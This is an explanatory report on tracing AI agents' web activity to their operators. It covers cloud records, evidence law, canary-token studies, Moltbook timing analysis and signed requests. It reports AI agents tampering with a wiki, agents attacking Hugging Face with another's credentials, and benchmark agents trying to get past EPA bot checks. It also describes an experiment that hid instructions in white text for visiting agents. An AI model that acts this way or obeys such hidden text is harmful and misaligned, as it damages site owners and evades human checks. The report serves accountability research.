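Separately from customers' flow logs, Microsoft has to know which customer is using an address at any moment to deliver traffic there. It does not state in its flow-log documentation how long it keeps that history. Microsoft may therefore still be able to identify a customer who never switched on flow logs, but nobody outside the company can count on it.

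### Why the answer usually stops at the customer

A provider can usually use an address, a port and a time to find the account and perhaps the virtual machine. It normally has no record of which task the customer assigned to that machine. The customer may run dozens of agents on one machine, each in its own container but all sharing the same network interface. The customer may also delete the machine after a few minutes and reuse its private address for another machine.

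Tracing a machine to a run requires the customer's schedule of which job ran where and when, and singling out one agent usually requires the transcript as well. In the wiki case, nearly all the edits came from Azure, so Microsoft could probably have determined whether the account belonged to OpenAI, but not which of the thousands of names belonged to which run.

The account holder may not be the operator. In the Hugging Face attack, the customer records of the cloud company Modal would have led to the organisation whose sandbox the agents were using, not to OpenAI. Similarly, when someone rents a machine through a reseller, the cloud provider's customer is the reseller, and only the reseller knows who rented the machine.

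### Who can get the records

The customer can read its own flow logs without asking anyone, so a developer can use them to check its agents' transcripts.

The provider's abuse team can look up an account after a complaint and warn or suspend the customer, but it doesn't have to identify the customer to the person who complained. A useful complaint gives the source address and port, the time in UTC, the website's own address and any known clock error. A volunteer can send one as easily as a company can, but may get only an automatic reply.

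In the United States, the Stored Communications Act prohibits providers from giving the government subscriber details such as email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers without a subpoena or other legal process, according to *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a statement by the digital-rights group CDT. A subpoena is usually enough for police to learn who holds an account, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of a customer's stored files, which might include the customer's flow logs.

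A company that an agent has harmed can also sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the provider to identify the account. Volunteers such as the Swarmchasers usually have no case to bring because they have not been harmed themselves, and investigating an agent does not give them a right to the records.

#### The EU's new orders

A new EU procedure for getting electronic evidence came into use on 18 August 2026, about a week before researchers came across the posts on DseWiki. It lets a judicial authority in one member state send an order to a provider's representative in another without going through that country's government. The procedure applies in every member state except Denmark. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* lists the covered services, which include communications services, IP numbering services and some cloud services.

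There are two kinds of order. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, a production order requires the provider to hand over data within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. A preservation order requires it to keep data for up to 60 days, extendable by 30. The rules cover subscriber details, IP addresses, traffic data and content, according to Bird & Bird's *e–Evidence Regulation*. The legal-services company HaystackID reports that a provider that ignores an order can be penalized up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

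A preservation order could be particularly useful for tracing agents because it would protect short-lived records while investigators decided what to request. It cannot recover records the provider has already deleted. The procedure may also be slow to work in practice, because Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in preparations for it by the Netherlands and many other countries.

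The orders are available only in criminal proceedings (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*). German prosecutors could perhaps have used one to ask Microsoft who held the addresses behind the wiki edits, but only if they suspected an offence. OpenAI disputes that its agents' tampering with the wiki amounted to attempted hacking.

### Should providers have to check who their customers are?

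A provider can identify only the customer it has on file, and that customer may have signed up under a false name. A January 2021 executive order directed the US Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the order, malicious foreign actors move to new machines and destroy evidence before officials can get records through legal process.

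Three years later, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring providers to have a written programme for verifying foreign customers. Foreign resellers would need one too, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. CDT says the details providers would have to keep include the customer's name, address, phone number and means of payment, along with the IP address and time of each access to the account. The access records might lead to the person controlling a machine even if the name on the account was false.

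The identity rule would have made little difference to the cases attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI is an American company, and its cloud providers already know who it is, but outsiders had no way to make them answer. The rule would help more when somebody anonymously rents a few machines to run a downloadable model, because no developer has a transcript in that case.

#### Privacy and cost

CDT supports the aim of tracking malicious use, but objects that providers would have to demand documents from American customers too, to confirm they are not foreign. It thinks that keeping so much personal information for so long could conflict with EU privacy law. It also objects to a separate duty to tell the government about foreign customers who train certain powerful AI models, because the Stored Communications Act prohibits providers from disclosing some of that information without legal process.

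Commerce could meet the last objection and keep identity checks by requiring providers to collect the information but hand it over only after an investigator obtains a subpoena. CDT suggests dropping the compelled disclosure and limiting how much data providers keep and for how long. Even then, providers would hold large collections of identity documents that thieves could steal.

Supporters of identity checks point out that other industries already have similar ones. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* is sceptical of copying them across the AI industry, and argues that officials would struggle to separate dangerous cyber work from the routine kind. A bank, by contrast, can easily tell whether a cash transaction is above the $10,000 reporting threshold. This is a good argument against making providers monitor what customers do, but a much weaker one against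 checking who they are when they open an account. The institute also wants governments to try heavier penalties and better-funded enforcement first, but neither would be much use against an operator whom nobody can identify.

The hosting industry's main worry is cost. The i2Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized firms, complained that the proposal gave too little guidance on what an adequate identity programme would involve and that Commerce had ignored how little access some providers have to customer information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for an assessment of the costs to small businesses and argued that good security practices would work better than identity checks. Security practices may well prevent more attacks, but an investigator three months later still needs to know who held the account.

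*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, shares the government's goal but calls the proposed measures ineffective. This criticism deserves attention partly because intruders can use somebody else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face. Even a careful identity check would then point to the account's owner rather than the intruder.

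#### Where the proposals stand

The 2024 proposal has not become law. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the government as considering them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's July 2026 summary of Commerce's agenda of trade-related rules did not list the proposal as pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn. It may have stalled without anyone formally withdrawing it.

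Commerce did issue a narrower rule on 19 November 2026, about remote access to advanced chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), companies need a licence to supply such chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to entities from China or certain other countries. Suppliers have to ask whether foreign data centres' customers include these entities, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers and data centres may need to find out about their customers' customers.

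This could improve records of who is behind a reseller, but only for very large amounts of computing power. An agent that edits wikis from an ordinary rented machine needs far less, and the model behind it may run somewhere else.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had previously said its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill that would let it regulate that service. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it also needed to pass the Senate.

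Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Two members of the House introduced it in June, and one of its sponsors said companies needed legal clarity before they could report misuse. These reports would go to the government, so the owner of a small wiki would still have to ask the provider or go to the police.

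## Test websites and benchmark runs that identify the model

A cloud provider can usually identify the account that rented a machine, but it may have no record of which AI model the machine was using. Outsiders sometimes try to find out by giving each visitor to a website slightly different content, then asking AI systems about the site to see which version each one repeats. Researchers call the planted details canary tokens, and use them to match an AI system to a particular visitor.

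### Twenty websites about invented people and companies

Seiden and colleagues used this method on commercial chatbots. Each of their 20 websites described a fictional person or company and had ten blanks for details such as a birthplace or a school. A program filled the blanks for each new visitor from large pools of made-up values, and showed returning visitors the same details. In one session, ChatGPT reported that a fictional painter had grown up in "Larrymouth" and moved to "Karenmouth". Those names could only have come from a visitor that had received them.

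The researchers counted two requests as coming from the same visitor if they had the same user-agent string and came from the same network. By this definition, the average site had 592 visitors, most of them probably bots. To help the chatbots find the sites, the researchers submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave and put hidden links to them on their own web pages.

The researchers waited two months, then asked 22 chatbots about every site in March and April 2026. They first asked for the details, then asked whether the chatbot had found other versions of the site, to bring out details that had reached it by a second route.

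A match required at least two tokens from the same visitor. The researchers ignored numbers, because a chatbot might mention 2024 for an unrelated reason. They also ignored names contained in longer ones, such as "Port" in "West Port", and values that two visitors had both received by accident. Of the 2,325 tokens found in the first round, 928 were discarded, nearly all because of these rules.

The researchers linked 18 of the 22 chatbots to at least one visitor. The other four (DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid) returned nothing about the sites. They may still have visited, since a chatbot can read a page and leave the details out of its answer.

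Six of the 18 chatbots (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) repeated details that the sites had given to visitors with ordinary browser strings. In the most extreme case, Kimi's first-round answers contained details given to visitors with 21 different browser strings, each matched on only one site. In the access logs, these visitors would have looked like 21 unrelated people. The researchers could connect them only because the details all appeared in Kimi's answers.

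#### A chatbot is not the same thing as its model

The experiment traces how a page reaches a product, but does not identify the model inside it. Microsoft's Copilot and DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai both use OpenAI's GPT models, yet Copilot repeated details given to Microsoft's Bingbot, and Duck.ai repeated details given to DuckDuckGo's own bot. A site owner would have seen these visits as coming from Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, not OpenAI.

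One crawler can supply several AI products. Claude, Venice and Mistral's Vibe all repeated details that the test sites had given to the search engine Brave's crawler. A site owner who finds that crawler in the log can't tell which of the three, if any, will use the page.

Results for a chatbot may not apply to agents from the same company either. The details that ChatGPT repeated had gone to OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, and the study found none that had gone to ChatGPT-User, the service that fetched pages from DseWiki.

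### Why one matching token is weak evidence

A chatbot that knows nothing about a site may make up an answer that matches a token by chance. Seiden and colleagues put the chance at roughly one in 1,000 for one token and one in a million for two. These are the odds of matching one particular visitor, so on a site with hundreds of visitors, a made-up answer is much more likely to match at least one of them.

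Suppose a site has 600 visitors, each with different values drawn from pools of 5,000, and the chatbot guesses at random.

| Invented details that match one visitor's tokens | Chance for one particular visitor | Chance for any of the 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 in 25 million | About 1 in 42,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 billion | About 1 in 208 million |

A single match is therefore almost useless as evidence. Two are much stronger, but if the chatbot makes up all ten details, any of 45 pairs could match, which raises the chance of two false matches to about one in 900. Chatbots also favour common names, so their guesses are not random.

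Most of the links in the study are well above the minimum. For example, ChatGPT repeated 68 tokens from 11 sites. The weakest links are those between Solar, a chatbot from the Korean company Upstage, and visitors using Safari and Firefox. These links are tentative because each rests on two tokens from one site.

#### Search engines and stored copies

When several AI companies use the same search index, adding more tokens does not help show which company sent a crawler. Suppose a search engine's crawler receives ten tokens, and chatbots A and B both get their results from that search engine. If both chatbots repeat all ten, this is overwhelming evidence that they used pages the crawler fetched, but no evidence that either company sent it. A chatbot whose company ran the crawler would repeat the same ten tokens.

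In the study, ten of the 18 chatbots repeated details given to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, so the researchers had to check whether these visitors were real crawlers or scrapers using a search engine's name. All the Googlebot visits that received the repeated details came from Google's own network. For Brave, the researchers looked up their sites on Brave Search and found details given to bots from the same network as the visitors they were checking.

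A visitor that looks like an ordinary browser is harder to check. The tokens would match whether the chatbot's developer sent the visitor or a scraping company collected the page and sold it to the developer.

A match also doesn't show that the AI system visited recently. The researchers later took ten of the sites offline and used a file on the other ten to ask all bots to stay away. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating content from both groups, at least partly because they or a search engine had stored it. To find out when a page was fetched, an investigator could change each visitor's tokens every day and record the changes.

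### Asking visitors for their names

A simpler experiment is to ask visiting agents who they are. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) reports a test of this, run from 12 to 23 April on computer scientist Martin Monperrus's website. Some pages contained instructions in tiny white text that people would not notice but a program reading the page's code would. The instructions were to open a logging address and include the agent's own name and a number showing which of three versions it had read.

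The log recorded 48 requests from outside, and none contained both the number and a real name. Ten or eleven contained the number (the published tables differ), and one contained a name without a number.

GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training material, opened the address four times, either leaving the name blank or sending the placeholder text in its place. *Prompt Injection Experiment* treats this as following the instructions without being able to fill in the name. But a crawler that copies anything resembling a web address would do the same, without any model having understood the request. *Prompt Injection Experiment* gives this explanation for visits from Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, because some of them included stray punctuation from the surrounding code.

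The only name received was "claude", from a visitor with the user-agent string of Baidu's search crawler. This is very weak evidence that the underlying model was Claude, because the name is as easy to fake as the string, and the sender could even have been a curious person. At least one outsider seems to have noticed the hidden text, because somebody reported it to the hosting company as a policy violation, which ended the experiment.

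A unique code for each page view would have been more useful than a name. A visitor could not have guessed the code, so a request containing it could have been traced to one entry in the site's access log, even if the request came from a different machine.

#### Agents that called themselves Claude

A larger case from October also shows why investigators should not rely on names. *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) gives a preliminary account of agents that used the link scanner urlquery.net to study Alibaba's map service. The agents were trying to find out what share of users went to each entrance of a park, museum, zoo or hospital. They were probably the same agents that emailed the Swarmchasers for help with Alibaba's maps. On 4 October alone, the scanner published 1,810 reports on 213 places, 202 of them labelled "claude".

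The volunteers concluded that the model was almost certainly not Claude, because the agents' programs resembled code from two Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 and Zhipu's GLM. Code is better evidence than a name because an agent writes it to complete a task, not to describe itself. But the code resembled that of both models, so it does not identify a single one. Models trained on one another's output may also write similar programs.

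Separate evidence makes Tencent the most likely operator, although it could have been running GLM or a mixture of models. The agents sent results to online inboxes, and machines on Tencent's cloud had created 14 of the 15 inboxes that the volunteers could read on 4 October. Requests also came through a proxy whose name began with "hy", like the names of Tencent's own models. A Tencent customer could have rented the machines, but would have had less reason to choose that name.

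Late in the day by UTC, the agents' labels carried the next day's date, which was already the date in China. This suggests that the operator had set the agents' clocks to Chinese time, but many Chinese companies would do that, so this does not help to identify the model.

### Benchmark runs with and without a named model

In October, volunteers writing for Transluce published three posts about agents that appeared to be working on set tasks.

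| Activity | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to register with the US environmental agency, the EPA, and to get past bot checks | Public benchmark runs | MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 |
| Analysis of a recording by Erroll Garner | A question in Humanity's Last Exam | Unknown |
| Searches of five historical newspaper archives | Possibly a new task | Unknown |

The exact version numbers for the EPA case probably came from records of the runs. A website's log would be unlikely to distinguish GLM 5 from GLM 5.2, but organisations that run public benchmarks often publish transcripts labelled with the model's name. If the volunteers used such transcripts, they started with a known model and looked for what it had done on the web, the reverse of how most investigators in this field work. The attribution would then be as reliable as the label, and the EPA's logs could confirm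 whether the requests arrived. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt to get past the checks succeeded.

Naming the models still would not show who ran them. The five models come from three developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI, which suggests that an outside tester was comparing them. A site owner who complained to the developers might be writing to companies that had no part in the runs. If the tester had downloaded a model, its developer might also have no record of the runs.

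The other two cases started from traces on public web services, with no labelled transcript for comparison. Like the DeepSearchQA question in the Department of Education case, the match with Humanity's Last Exam identifies the task but not the model. For the newspaper searches, the volunteers did not even have a known question to match.

An experiment might narrow down which model was involved in the Garner case. Splitting code across dozens of web addresses, as one agent did, is distinctive. Researchers could give several models the same question and tools and count how often each does this. If model A did it in 30% of runs and model B in 3% (invented numbers), seeing it once would multiply the odds of A over B by ten. But an operator's instructions could easily change these percentages, and an untested model might do it even more often.

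### When these methods can help

Canary tokens work only if an investigator prepares the site before the visit. They cannot identify visitors to pages that gave everyone the same text, which rules them out for nearly all the past traffic in the 2026 cases. Preparation also takes time. Seiden and colleagues waited two months for their sites to spread through search engines, while the agents on DseWiki did nearly all their editing in one month.

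The investigator also has to see what the AI system does with the content. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but an agent in an internal test normally gives its answer only to its operator. The DseWiki agents were an exception because they posted answers in public. If a statistics site had given every visitor a slightly different copy of a file, those posts might have shown which download an answer came from. But a real statistics site can't give people different figures without misleading them, and a harmless difference, such as the order of the rows, would probably not show up in a short answer.

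The study's definition of a visitor would be too broad to tell many agents apart. If OpenAI and one of its customers both ran agents on Azure with the same browser string, the site would give them identical tokens. Seiden and colleagues suggest adding more detail, such as how a visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection, but that detail would not separate two operators who used the same software. Giving every request a new token could separate them, if the investigator could see the agents' answers and knew whose they were.

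Unreleased models are the hardest to identify from outside. Outsiders could not prompt the internal OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack for code samples. Comparing the attackers' code with code from OpenAI's public models might have suggested that a related model wrote it, but could not have shown which internal model was responsible.

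## Moltbook: telling autonomous agents from people

Even when investigators know which model an agent uses, they may not know whether it acted on its own or a person told it what to do. This was the main question on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, except that agents post, comment and vote while people are only supposed to watch. Each Moltbook name belongs to a registered account, unlike the made-up names on DseWiki. Anyone can therefore collect an account's posts and see when it made each one, but the owner's instructions are private.

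The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that owners install on their own machines. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at set intervals to read Moltbook and decide whether to post. The owner can also tell it to post at any time. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, some in much more detail than others. Agents therefore differ in how autonomous they are, and one that posts only on its heartbeat schedule can still promote whatever its owner put in the file.

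In Moltbook's first days, agents seemed to claim consciousness, start a religion about crustaceans and declare hostility to humanity, and newspapers around the world covered these posts. But people could fake such posts, because the platform had left its database open and anyone could post as any agent. Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to tell agents' posts from people's using the times at which accounts posted (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*).

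### Measuring how regular an account is

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over the fourteen days to 10 February. The idea was that a heartbeat produces evenly spaced posts, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. To measure this, Li used the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

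The standard deviation measures how far the intervals typically are from their mean. Here are two invented accounts that each post six times in 20 hours.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Posting times | 12:00, 16:00, 20:10, 00:00, 04:05, 08:00 | 12:00, 12:10, 12:30, 22:30, 23:00, 08:00 |
| Intervals in minutes | 240, 250, 230, 245, 235 | 10, 20, 600, 30, 540 |
| Mean interval | 240 | 240 |
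| Standard deviation | About 7 | About 270 |
| CoV | About 0.03 | About 1.1 |

Account A's intervals differ from the mean by 0, 10, 10, 5 and 5 minutes. The squares of these differences average 50, and the square root of 50 is about 7. Dividing by the mean of 240 minutes gives a CoV of 0.03. Account B has the same mean interval, but its posts come in bursts with long gaps between them, so its CoV is nearly 40 times as high.

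Li left out comments because agents often write them in reaction to others. Li also left out accounts with fewer than five posts, which excluded 82% of the accounts and left 9,838.

| CoV | Li's label | Share of the 9,838 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 5.9% |
| 0.3–0.5 | Regular | 9.4% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Mixed | 29.9% |
| 1.0–2.0 | Irregular | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 16.9% |

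Li treats the first two classes as autonomous (15.3%) and the last two as human-influenced (54.8%).

These thresholds would misclassify many agents that nobody was prompting, because an agent can wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, its CoV will be about √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the times it wakes has a CoV of about 0.71, which counts as mixed. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous.

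An agent that posts at random times has a CoV of about 1, which is the threshold for human influence. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains why an agent might post this way if it only reacts to other agents' posts, which arrive at random. The median CoV in Li's data was 1.08, so many of the "human-influenced" accounts were not much more irregular than random posting.

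The length of the heartbeat is also uncertain. Li gives a minimum of four hours, but the accounts in the autonomous classes posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about every two hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a check every 30 minutes and report that the platform changed its instructions to agents six times in 40 days. An agent that followed a new instruction could change its rhythm without its owner doing anything.

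### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li's main evidence for the method comes from a shutdown. Moltbook went offline because of the open database and restarted on 3 February. The restart cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an event that affects two groups differently without a researcher arranging it.

Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. This is much higher than both the 36.9% that Li calls the "overall" figure and the actual full-sample figure of 54.8%.

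The result suggests that irregular accounts tended to have attentive owners, who might also prompt their agents more often. But a person had to reconnect every agent, including those that otherwise ran by themselves. The order in which accounts returned therefore shows how quickly their owners noticed the restart, not who decided what to post. For example, a hobbyist might reconnect an agent within minutes and then let it post unprompted for a week.

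The shutdown may also have made accounts look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for ten days, not counting a 44-hour gap partway through. Its CoV would be zero without the gap but is about 1.1 with it, which Li would class as human-influenced. Li mentions removing intervals of less than a second, but not the interval that spans the shutdown. If that interval stayed in, any account that posted before the shutdown and soon after it would tend to look irregular, whoever controlled it. Accounts that posted only before or only after would not be affected.

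Li also reports a seemingly opposite result. Between 3 and 6 February, 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li attributes this to heartbeat agents coming back first because they needed no manual reconnection. Both percentages could be right because they cover different periods, but the two explanations contradict each other.

The length of the shutdown is also uncertain. Li gives it as 44 hours, but the stated start and end times, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Elsewhere Li dates the shutdown to 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. However, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Moltbook posts dated up to 2 February for *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, and *MoltNet* (2026) lists several other datasets that cover that day. The site may therefore have been only partly offline.

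A better test would classify accounts using only their posts from before the shutdown, then check which returned first. It would also compare accounts that had posted about equally often.

### Who started the viral posts

Li searched for the first post or comment on each of six viral themes, checked the timing of the account that wrote it, and measured how much the theme declined after the restart.

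| Theme | First account's timing | Decline in share of content after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| The crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that people were behind most of the viral themes and stresses that none began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the accounts that started these themes could be classified. Since 15.3% of all classified accounts counted as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

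The first account to use one of a theme's keywords may not have started the theme either. For example, the keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in fields such as quantum computing.

The declines are weak evidence of human control too. The phrase "my human" declined more than the religion did, yet Li attributes the phrase to the platform's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A theme can also decline because it has gone out of fashion.

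There is more direct evidence, which doesn't depend on posting rhythm, that people were involved in some of the most famous examples. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several viral screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook.

### Linking accounts by coordinated timing

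Timing can also suggest that several accounts have the same operator. Li found four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of the 405,707 collected in the first part of the study. Those comments were about 3.4% of the 3.86 million the platform had recorded by 10 February, although the four accounts may have written others that Li did not collect.

At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. The abstract describes this as "sub-second coordination", but the sub-second gaps were between successive comments by the same account. They are good evidence of automation but do not link one account to another.

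The 12-second gaps could link the accounts. If two unrelated accounts each comment at a random moment in the hour after a post appears, there is about a 0.7% chance that they comment within 12 seconds of each other. It would be almost impossible for this to happen by coincidence on hundreds of posts, but a single program working through a list of posts and switching between accounts would easily produce such gaps.

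But unrelated bots can also react to the same event. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments on Moltbook arrived within 55 seconds. If two accounts both comment at random moments in the first minute, the chance that their comments are less than 12 seconds apart rises to 36%. This is probably not the main explanation for Li's four accounts, because they took about 12 minutes on average to respond to a new post. Comparing their gaps with those between other fast commenters on the same posts would help check this.

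Nearly all of the four accounts' comments with usable timestamps were from 5 February, and the accounts were almost inactive afterwards. This timing is some evidence that the accounts shared an operator, but it is weakened by the fact that commenting across the whole platform peaked at around the same time.

The text of each account's comments, however, was more varied than an average account's, which Li says counts against a single operator. One operator could have used many different prompts, or several people could have used the same commenting service. The timing is therefore better evidence of a shared program than of a single person, and it does not identify the program or the person.

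*Agents in the Wild* (2026) combines timing with other clues, including identical text and numbered names. To compare timing, it divides the day into ten-minute windows. If account A is active in 40 windows, account B in 50, and both in 30, then at least one is active in 60, and the score is 30/60, or 0.5. Unrelated agents scheduled to run on the hour could also score highly.

Identical text can also wrongly suggest that accounts share an owner. The largest operation in *Agents in the Wild* consists of 2,411 identical posts under 136 names. Each post is an instruction to create a cryptocurrency token. If the token system required that exact wording, 136 separate owners would also have posted identical text.

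### Later tests of the method

Later studies give good reason to doubt that irregular timing means human influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of a 40-day period. They classed 99 as irregular, yet most were obviously automated. The busiest took 58,995 actions, with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. These accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which gives a high CoV. The comparison with Li is not exact, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and set the threshold for "irregular" at 0.7.

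Luo and colleagues applied Li's threshold to 10,659 pairs of agents and owners to check whether human-controlled accounts were distorting their own results. The threshold flagged 2,142 agents as human-influenced, about half of those with enough posts to measure. A second method, which looked for signs such as long daily breaks and little activity overnight, flagged only 942. At least 1,200 agents therefore counted as human-influenced under Li's threshold but not under the second method. The second method defines night by US Eastern Time, so an owner in Beijing who posted all day could be misclassified as an autonomous agent.

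An account's posting hours are ambiguous even when the time zone is right. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that some of the 20 most active agents posted mostly within two to six hours of the day. Those hours could be a person's free time or the time when the owner's computer was on.

Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent is autonomous. Li acknowledges that a person could schedule prompts at even intervals. A script that posts the same advertisement every four hours would look more autonomous than an AI agent that sometimes chose not to post. Operators who knew about the method could also add random delays. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of six web agents, found that request timing depended largely on how the agent software was built and might change with the task or website.

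Other clues have not confirmed Li's classification. In the first version of the paper, dated 7 February and based on less data, Li reported that timing agreed with clues from the posts' content and the accounts' owners. With the larger dataset, Li found no significant association between timing and either kind of clue. Li suggests that timing and content capture different aspects of human influence. This is possible, but the same result would be expected if timing did not measure human influence at all.

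*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that no outside observer can tell whether a single post was autonomous, because the owner could have privately told the agent to write about that topic at that time. The paper allows one exception: if an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write an instruction, it probably acted alone. Investigators can still work with probabilities. For example, an owner could have dictated thousands of evenly spaced posts, but this is unlikely.

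Estimating those probabilities requires accounts whose history is known, and Li had none. Researchers could create some by running their own agents, as described in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). In that study, researchers ran Moltbook agents on a 20-minute schedule for a week. Each agent completed about 400 of the 504 scheduled sessions, and the researchers restarted some agents by hand after technical faults. Someone could run such agents alongside others that people prompted at recorded times, then give an analyst only the posting times. The analyst's errors would show how often the method misclassifies a faulty connection as a person.

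## Signed requests and agent identifiers

Li had to infer who controlled a Moltbook account from its posting times, and the researchers who found DseWiki had to infer its operator from addresses, names and visits. None of these clues was meant to identify an agent. Several companies and researchers now want agents to carry identification that websites can check. The most developed proposal is to put a digital signature on each web request.

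### How an agent signs a request

A digital signature uses two linked codes, called keys. The private key produces signatures, and the public key can only check them, so the signer can safely publish it. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), also known as RFC 9421, sets out a general way of signing web traffic. The Web Bot Auth group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is adapting this method for bots and agents. The group's current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Meunier works for Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

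The process has four steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. Before sending a request, the agent's software chooses which parts to sign, adds a start time and an expiry time, and computes a signature with the private key.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra header fields, which contain the signature, the list of signed parts and the address of the operator's keys.
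4. The site fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature against the request it received.

The invented request for hospital-bed figures might look like this with a signature (the long codes are cut short):

```
GET /tables/beds.csv?ref=heron-4417 HTTP/1.1
Host: data.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@target-uri" "signature-agent";key="sig");
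   created=1773308466;expires=1773308526;keyid="q7Zk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:Jx04...:
```

The agent signed the method ("GET"), the full web address and the location of its operator's keys. The two long numbers are Unix timestamps that make the signature valid for one minute from 09:41:06 UTC on 12 March. If somebody changed "heron-4417" in transit, the signature check would fail.

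The draft allows an agent to sign only the site's name and the location of the keys. Anyone who sees such a request can attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it does not check for reused signatures, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). A signature also doesn't cover text in the body of a request unless the agent adds and signs a short code computed from that text.

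### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed those parts of the request, but it doesn't identify the company. Anyone could register a domain with "openai" in its name, publish a key there and send valid signatures, so a site also has to know which domains belong to OpenAI. Meunier and Major add that a signature is no evidence that the agent is harmless or has permission for what it is doing.

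| Method | What a match shows | How someone can forge it | How it can fail for a genuine agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | What software the visitor claims to use | Copy the string | The agent uses an ordinary browser's string |
| Published address list | The request came from an address that the company lists | Send from a listed address that other cloud customers also use | The list is out of date, or the agent goes through a relay |
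| Signature | Someone with the private key signed the listed parts | Steal the key, or reuse a signature before it expires | The agent doesn't sign, a proxy changes a signed part, or the site can't fetch the public key |

For tracing, a signature's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the source address. An operator can move its agents between cloud providers, or share an egress address with other tenants, and the signature still leads to the same keys. It is also evidence that other people can check, since a site owner could invent an access log entry but could not forge a valid signature without the operator's private key.

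A visitor that calls itself Claude but sends no signature from Anthropic may be an impostor or a real Claude agent that doesn't sign its requests. Meunier and Major say that a site's operator learns nothing about a sender from an unsigned request, not even whether the sender is a person or a program.

### Who signs, and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the latest edition of the index, covers 30 agent products. Only seven published stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a site could check. For 21, the index found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests.

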